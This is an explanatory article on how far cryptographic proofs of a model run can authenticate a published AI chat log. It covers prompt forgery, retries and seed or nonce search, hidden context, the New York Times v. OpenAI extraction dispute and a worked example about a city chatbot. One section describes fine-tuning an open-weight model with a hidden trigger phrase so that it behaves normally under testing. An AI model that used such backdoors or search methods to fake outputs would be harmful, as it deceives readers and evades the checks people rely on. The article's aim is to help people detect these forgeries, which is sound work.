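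The follow-up *Progressive Cramming* (2026) requires perfect rather than almost perfect reconstruction. It adds tokens to the target one at a time and checks the reconstruction at each step, which gives an exact limit for each text. The limit depended on the model reconstructing the text as well as on the size of the vector. The crammed vectors also impaired the model's other abilities, so they do not seem to work like a compact summary that the model can use.

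### Using a prompt on another model

A forger who can't get a closed model's weights might search for a prompt on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites several earlier findings that such prompts can transfer between model families. It also found that they consist mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a simple classifier using the model's internal values can distinguish them from normal language. A provider could use such a classifier to flag them.

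Recent tests of whether prompts made for one model work on others have used looser goals than producing an exact text. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the worked examples in prompts for six models, then tried each shortened prompt on the other five. Most still worked. Prompts shortened for Gemma 2 9B scored an average of 96.7% on the other models, and those for Mistral Small 24B scored 88.8%. The score measures whether the answers satisfied the task's constraints, which many different texts could do.

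*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and found less even transfer. A prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, but the benefit depended on which model received the prompt. Helpful chess advice can work on another model because any capable model can use it. A gibberish prompt that fails when one token changes seems much less likely to make a different model produce the same 20-token sentence.

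### Success rates by target

The tests behind these figures used different models and different definitions of success, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Target | Control allowed | Success rate | Models and release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters, 30 to 3,000 | An instruction that contains the text | Nearly 100% | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 (2026) |
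| Two-symbol strings with recurring patterns, 128 to 4,095 units | An instruction that contains the text | Falls with length, often well below 50% | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three others (2026) |
| Each entry in the vocabulary | An instruction that contains the text | 90% to 93% | Ten open-weight models (2023 to 2026) |
| True next token of a Wikipedia passage | Up to 10 tokens before the passage | Over 97% | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b (2023) |
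| Each of the 75 likeliest next tokens | Up to 10 tokens before the passage | At least 85% | Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b, Llama-7b (2023) |
| Tokens from the whole ranking | Up to 10 tokens before the passage | 46% | Falcon-7b (2023) |
| Sentences of up to 10 tokens | A 20-token prompt | 91% and 71% | Vicuna and Llama 2 7B (2023) |
| Sentences of more than 22 tokens | A 20-token prompt | Under 20% and under 10% | Vicuna and Llama 2 7B (2023) |
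| Random strings of tokens | A 20-token prompt | Under 3% | Llama 2 and Vicuna (2023) |
| Famous quotations | A prompt shorter than the text | Almost 50% | Pythia-1.4B (2023) |
| Random strings and news published after training | A prompt shorter than the text | 0% | Pythia (2023) |
| Texts of up to 1,568 tokens | One trained vector, which nobody can type | Near-perfect reconstruction at best | Open-weight models (up to early 2025) |

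## What a verified run rules out and what it leaves open

A person who publishes a chat log with a valid proof of the run cannot have made up the reply. They could still have asked the same question many times and published the reply they preferred, or told the model what to write. How much the proof rules out depends on what its statement covers.

### What the statement excludes

Solberg's full statement excludes the following.

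| Suspicion | What excludes it | What the verifier still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A person typed the reply | The rule that selects each token from the logits and the seed | That the proof covers every token of the reply |
| Someone changed a word | The token rule, because a substitute falls outside the selected interval | That the tolerance is too small to hide one word |
| Another model wrote the reply | The weight commitment and the token rule | That the commitment belongs to the named model |
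| The provider altered or compressed the weights | The weight commitment | That it fixes the advertised version |
| Someone altered the prompt | The prompt's tokens, which also help to set the seed | That the published log contains the same tokens |
| Someone cut off the end | The stopping rule | That the reply ends with a stop token or at the stated limit |
| The provider reused an old sampled reply | The nonce | That the nonce was new |

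A proof that covers only the last token rules out much less. Unlike Solberg's statement, Song's includes the reason the reply ended, so a reader can tell a finished answer from one that hit a length limit. It also includes a session identifier and values for the state of the conversation before and after the reply, which link the turns in a chain. A reader who checks the whole chain should notice a missing or invented turn.

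### Retrying until the answer comes

A proof covers one run and contains no trace of the runs that the prover threw away. If a reply has probability $p$ in each run, the chance of getting it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n,$$

and the average number of runs needed is $1/p$. A reply with a 1% chance appears at least once in 100 runs with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634$, or 63%. A longer reply may have a log-probability of −20, which means $p = e^{-20}$, or about one in 490 million.

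| Probability of the reply | Average runs needed | Runs for a 95% chance | Chance within 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 9.5% |
| $e^{-20}$ | 490 million | 1.5 billion | 0.00002% |

These figures are for one exact wording, but someone who wants a scandal will accept many. If 10,000 wordings each have a log-probability of −20, one of them will appear after about 49,000 runs on average.

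Retrying one turn at a time takes far fewer replies than repeating a whole conversation. Suppose someone wants five replies in a row to go a certain way, and each does so 10% of the time. All five will go that way in one of every 100,000 conversations, on average. But a user who regenerates each reply until it goes that way before asking the next question needs only about 50 replies in total. The finished log looks the same either way, and every reply in it has a valid proof.

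A person who has the weights and controls the seed can search for a seed that produces a desired reply after running the model over that reply once. This teacher-forced pass gives the interval the random value must fall in at each position. Testing a seed then usually takes only a few hash calculations, because most seeds fail within the first few tokens. A computer testing five million seeds per second would get through 490 million in under two minutes.

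In Solberg's system, the client's nonce protects the client from a dishonest server, but it does not protect the public from a dishonest client. If the user who publishes the log also chose the nonce, and the model has open weights, the user could have tried many nonces privately and sent the server only a favorable one. In Song's system, the provider could do the searching, because it adds a nonce of its own and the guarantee explicitly does not cover a provider that tries many of them.

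### Limiting the number of tries

Someone other than the prover has to choose the nonce, after the prover has fixed the prompt. The prover could send the verifier a hash of the complete input and settings, the verifier could send back a nonce, and the service could then run the model once. A reply that the model has a 1% chance of giving would then appear 1% of the time. If the prover asks for more nonces, the verifier can count them. After $n$ nonces, the chance that a reply with probability $p$ per run has appeared at least once is at most $np$.

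The order matters because the seed depends partly on the prompt. A prover who already has the nonce can add a space to the prompt to get a new seed, and so another try. A prompt with 30 places where either of two wordings would do has $2^{30}$ versions, about 1.1 billion. If each version gives the desired reply with a log-probability of −20, on average about two will produce it under the verifier's nonce, and the chance that at least one will is 89%. This search takes more compute than a search for seeds, because each version needs at least the start of a new run. Greedy decoding does not prevent it, since a small change to the prompt can change a greedy reply too.

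A complete log of runs exposes the failures. If it contains 100 runs of one prompt and the reply appears once, the reply's probability is probably between 0.03% and 5.4%. The log must cover every account the prover used, and it cannot cover runs of an open-weight model on the prover's own computer. The service must also be unable to leave out embarrassing runs. Guan's AEX format helps here by letting a client mark the signature as required. A service that can't provide one should then return an error instead of an unsigned reply.

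The prover can still design the prompt to produce a chosen output, even if the verifier supplies the nonce, the prompt is fixed in advance and the log is complete. Those measures limit the prover's ability to get that output by chance over repeated runs. But current models nearly always repeat an ordinary sentence on request, so a prover who commits to a prompt containing such a request will usually succeed on the first run. A reader has to see the prompt to judge how it was designed.

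Readers can also have the prompt rerun with new nonces to measure how typical the reply is without relying on the prover's records. If the reply does not appear in 300 new runs, they can be 95% confident that its probability is below 1%.

### Context that the reader doesn't see

The proof ties the reply to the complete input, but whoever publishes the log decides how much of the input to show. A screenshot of "Is the bridge safe?" and "No." may leave out an earlier request to answer every question with "No". Solberg's verifier would receive that request with the other tokens, but a reader given only the screenshot and a note that the proof passed would not see it.

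In Song's system, a valid proof shows that the provider used the hidden prompt it committed to, but not what that prompt contained. A provider could publish a second commitment for the same weights with a hidden instruction about the bridge, and proofs under that commitment would be just as valid. A reader should compare the commitment in the proof with the one ordinary customers get.

Words that the user writes in the model's place are also part of the input, so the token rule doesn't apply to them. Suppose a user writes "Engineers have warned for years that the bridge" and the model adds "is unsafe." The proof covers only "is unsafe.", but a log kept carelessly or dishonestly could show the whole sentence as the model's.

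An interface that lets the user supply the opening of a reply also makes retrying much easier. If each token of a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.5, generating the whole reply in a single run would take about $2^{100}$ attempts. A user who keeps every token that fits and retries only the next one needs about 200. In the final request, 99 tokens are input and the model generates one. If the statement separates the prompt from the reply, anyone who checks where the reply begins can see this.

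Song's system also prevents a user from typing characters that become a real marker for the start of the model's turn. It divides the input into labeled segments, such as ordinary text, tool results and control markers, and converts each segment into tokens separately. Only the control segments can produce real markers.

Many models can call tools, such as a search engine or a program that opens files, and the results become part of the input. Song's proofs explicitly do not guarantee that tool results are true. If a search returns a fake inspection report, the model may summarize it faithfully, and the proof will still be valid. Song's system also keeps tool results in the private part of the proof, so a reader may not know that there was a report unless the provider or the user discloses it.

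### Weights prepared before the commitment

A commitment fixes a model's weights from the moment it is published, but it doesn't show how they were trained. A person could take an open-weight model, train it briefly on conversations in which it calls the bridge unsafe, publish a commitment to the result and ask "Is the bridge safe?" The prompt would be neutral, the proof would be valid, and the person wouldn't need to rerun the model to get the answer they wanted. The training could also tie that answer to an unusual phrase in the question, so that the model behaved normally when other people tested it without the phrase.

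For a well-known open-weight model, a verifier can check for tampering by recomputing the commitment from the developer's release. A match rules out changes made after the release, but not something the developer put in the model beforehand. For a closed model, special preparation is less likely if the provider published the commitment long before the dispute and the commitment covers the service all customers use. Proof-of-learning cannot yet reliably show what happened in training.

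The commitment date can also show what the weights could not contain. If a developer published a model's weights in January, the model cannot have learned in training about cracks that inspectors found in March. An accurate description of those cracks in its reply almost certainly relies on information from the input.

In the earlier example, a valid proof does not show whether the bridge is safe. The model answered "No" because the random value was 0.72. With a value of 0.5, it would have answered "Yes", and the proof would have been equally valid.

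### The New York Times and OpenAI

The copyright suit between The New York Times and OpenAI is largely about training, but it also concerns how the newspaper got GPT-4 to reproduce its articles. The New York Times (2023) attached an exhibit to its complaint with one hundred examples in which GPT-4 continues an article from its opening. Given the first 21 words of an article about Russian bounties in Afghanistan, GPT-4 produced about 180 words that differ from the original only in a missing "that". Another prompt is just seven words long. The exhibit's introduction lists what each example contains (the article's address, the prompt, the reply and the original text) but does not give the number of attempts.

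OpenAI objected to how the Times obtained the examples. Fortune (2024) reported that the company called such copying a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had manipulated its prompts and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". In a court filing quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. According to the filing, this person needed tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts to exploit a bug, and had to supply parts of the articles.

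The New York Times called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". Its *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024) states that the prompts were simply the first few words or sentences of Times articles, and that the prompting was necessary only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

This argument is about prompts and discarded attempts, so a proof of each run would not have settled it. A complete log would have been more useful. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit*, OpenAI asked the court to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit. It also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

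Repeated attempts can't explain the Afghanistan example. Even if a model that had never seen the article could guess each of its next 178 words correctly half the time, which is generous, it would need about $4 \times 10^{53}$ attempts to get them all right. Unless the prompt contained more of the article than the exhibit shows, GPT-4 must have stored most of the wording in its weights. But the exhibit doesn't show how often a user would receive such a text. To estimate that, we would need to know whether the one hundred examples came from two hundred attempts or fifty thousand.

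OpenAI's case now rests on how rarely ChatGPT copies the publishers' articles. Its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. The rates it quotes from the publishers' own experts are no higher. In another test, OpenAI's expert asked questions about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. More than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles yielded an average of 2.3% of their content.

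According to the same memorandum, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot access. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and under 4.4% of the text of those articles on average. These low rates are good evidence that ordinary use seldom produces long copies. They are weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because better prompts might have extracted more and OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests.

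The publishers have accused OpenAI of selecting evidence too. OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, but a judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample of 20 million (The National Law Review, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a later order for 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter against such copying. Logs recorded after the filter was introduced would understate what the model could produce without it. In July, the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding its tools for searching them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

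On September 4, 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule in the case without a trial. The main question is whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. OpenAI argues that training extracted patterns and facts to generate new text. The publishers reply that both the articles and the chatbot's answers serve to deliver news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). PPC Land reports that the publishers are not yet seeking a ruling on OpenAI's outputs because they want the court to decide on sanctions first. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6 and had not ruled by the middle of the month, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

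### Judging a scandalous chat log

Suppose a screenshot spreads online in which a user asks a city's help chatbot, "Is the Mill Street bridge safe?" and the chatbot replies, "No. We found cracks in March, and the mayor's office told us to keep quiet." The city calls the screenshot a fake. The user then publishes a proof in Solberg's format, and a newspaper asks an engineer to examine it.

The proof passes. It covers every token of the reply and the stopping rule, and it allows no mismatches, so nobody typed the sentence, edited it or cut off a later correction such as "This is only a story." The weight commitment also matches the January release of a well-known open-weight model, so the city is wrong to call the reply a fake.

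The engineer then looks at the prompt. The question in the screenshot has about ten tokens, but the prompt in the statement has 1,140. It begins with the city's system prompt. The user then pasted in a memo about cracks in the bridge and asked the chatbot to play a guilty official in a thriller. The prompt also includes an earlier reply in which the chatbot agrees to stay in character. The proof doesn't cover that reply, and the user may have written it.

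The model's weights date from January and the cracks supposedly appeared in March, so the model cannot have learned about them in training. Its description of the cracks either came from the memo or was made up.

The user also chose the nonce, so the engineer asks the city for its logs and finds 37 runs with the same input. A teacher-forced pass gives the exact reply a probability of 2% in the full context. The chance of getting it at least once in 37 runs is therefore 53%, so the user didn't need unusual luck. With only the system prompt and the question, the reply has a log-probability of −31, and getting it would take about 29 trillion runs on average.

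The accusation matters more than its exact wording, so the engineer also has the model answer 3,000 times in each context, with new nonces, and counts the replies that mention a cover-up. There are 2,100 in the full context and none with only the system prompt and the question, which puts the rate in the second case below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The newspaper can report that the model produced the sentence and that the user's story and memo prompted it, but the sentence is not evidence of a cover-up. The memo might be evidence if it is real. The newspaper would have to establish that as it would with any leaked document, by asking who wrote it and inspecting the city's records.

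The result would be more troubling if the prompt had contained only the city's instructions and the question, and a cover-up had come up in 30% of new runs. The city would then be running a chatbot that regularly produces accusations against the mayor's office. But weights from January could not contain information about events in March, so the likely explanation would be an invented story or something in the city's instructions.

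A reader who comes across such a log can ask:

- Does it show the whole context, including the system prompt, earlier turns, tool results and any words that someone wrote in the model's place?
- Who chose the prompt, who chose the seed or nonce, and which came first?
- How many attempts did it take, and who kept count?
- Which tokens did the verifier check: the whole reply, a random sample or only the last one?
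- What tolerance did the check allow, and could the word that matters have slipped through?
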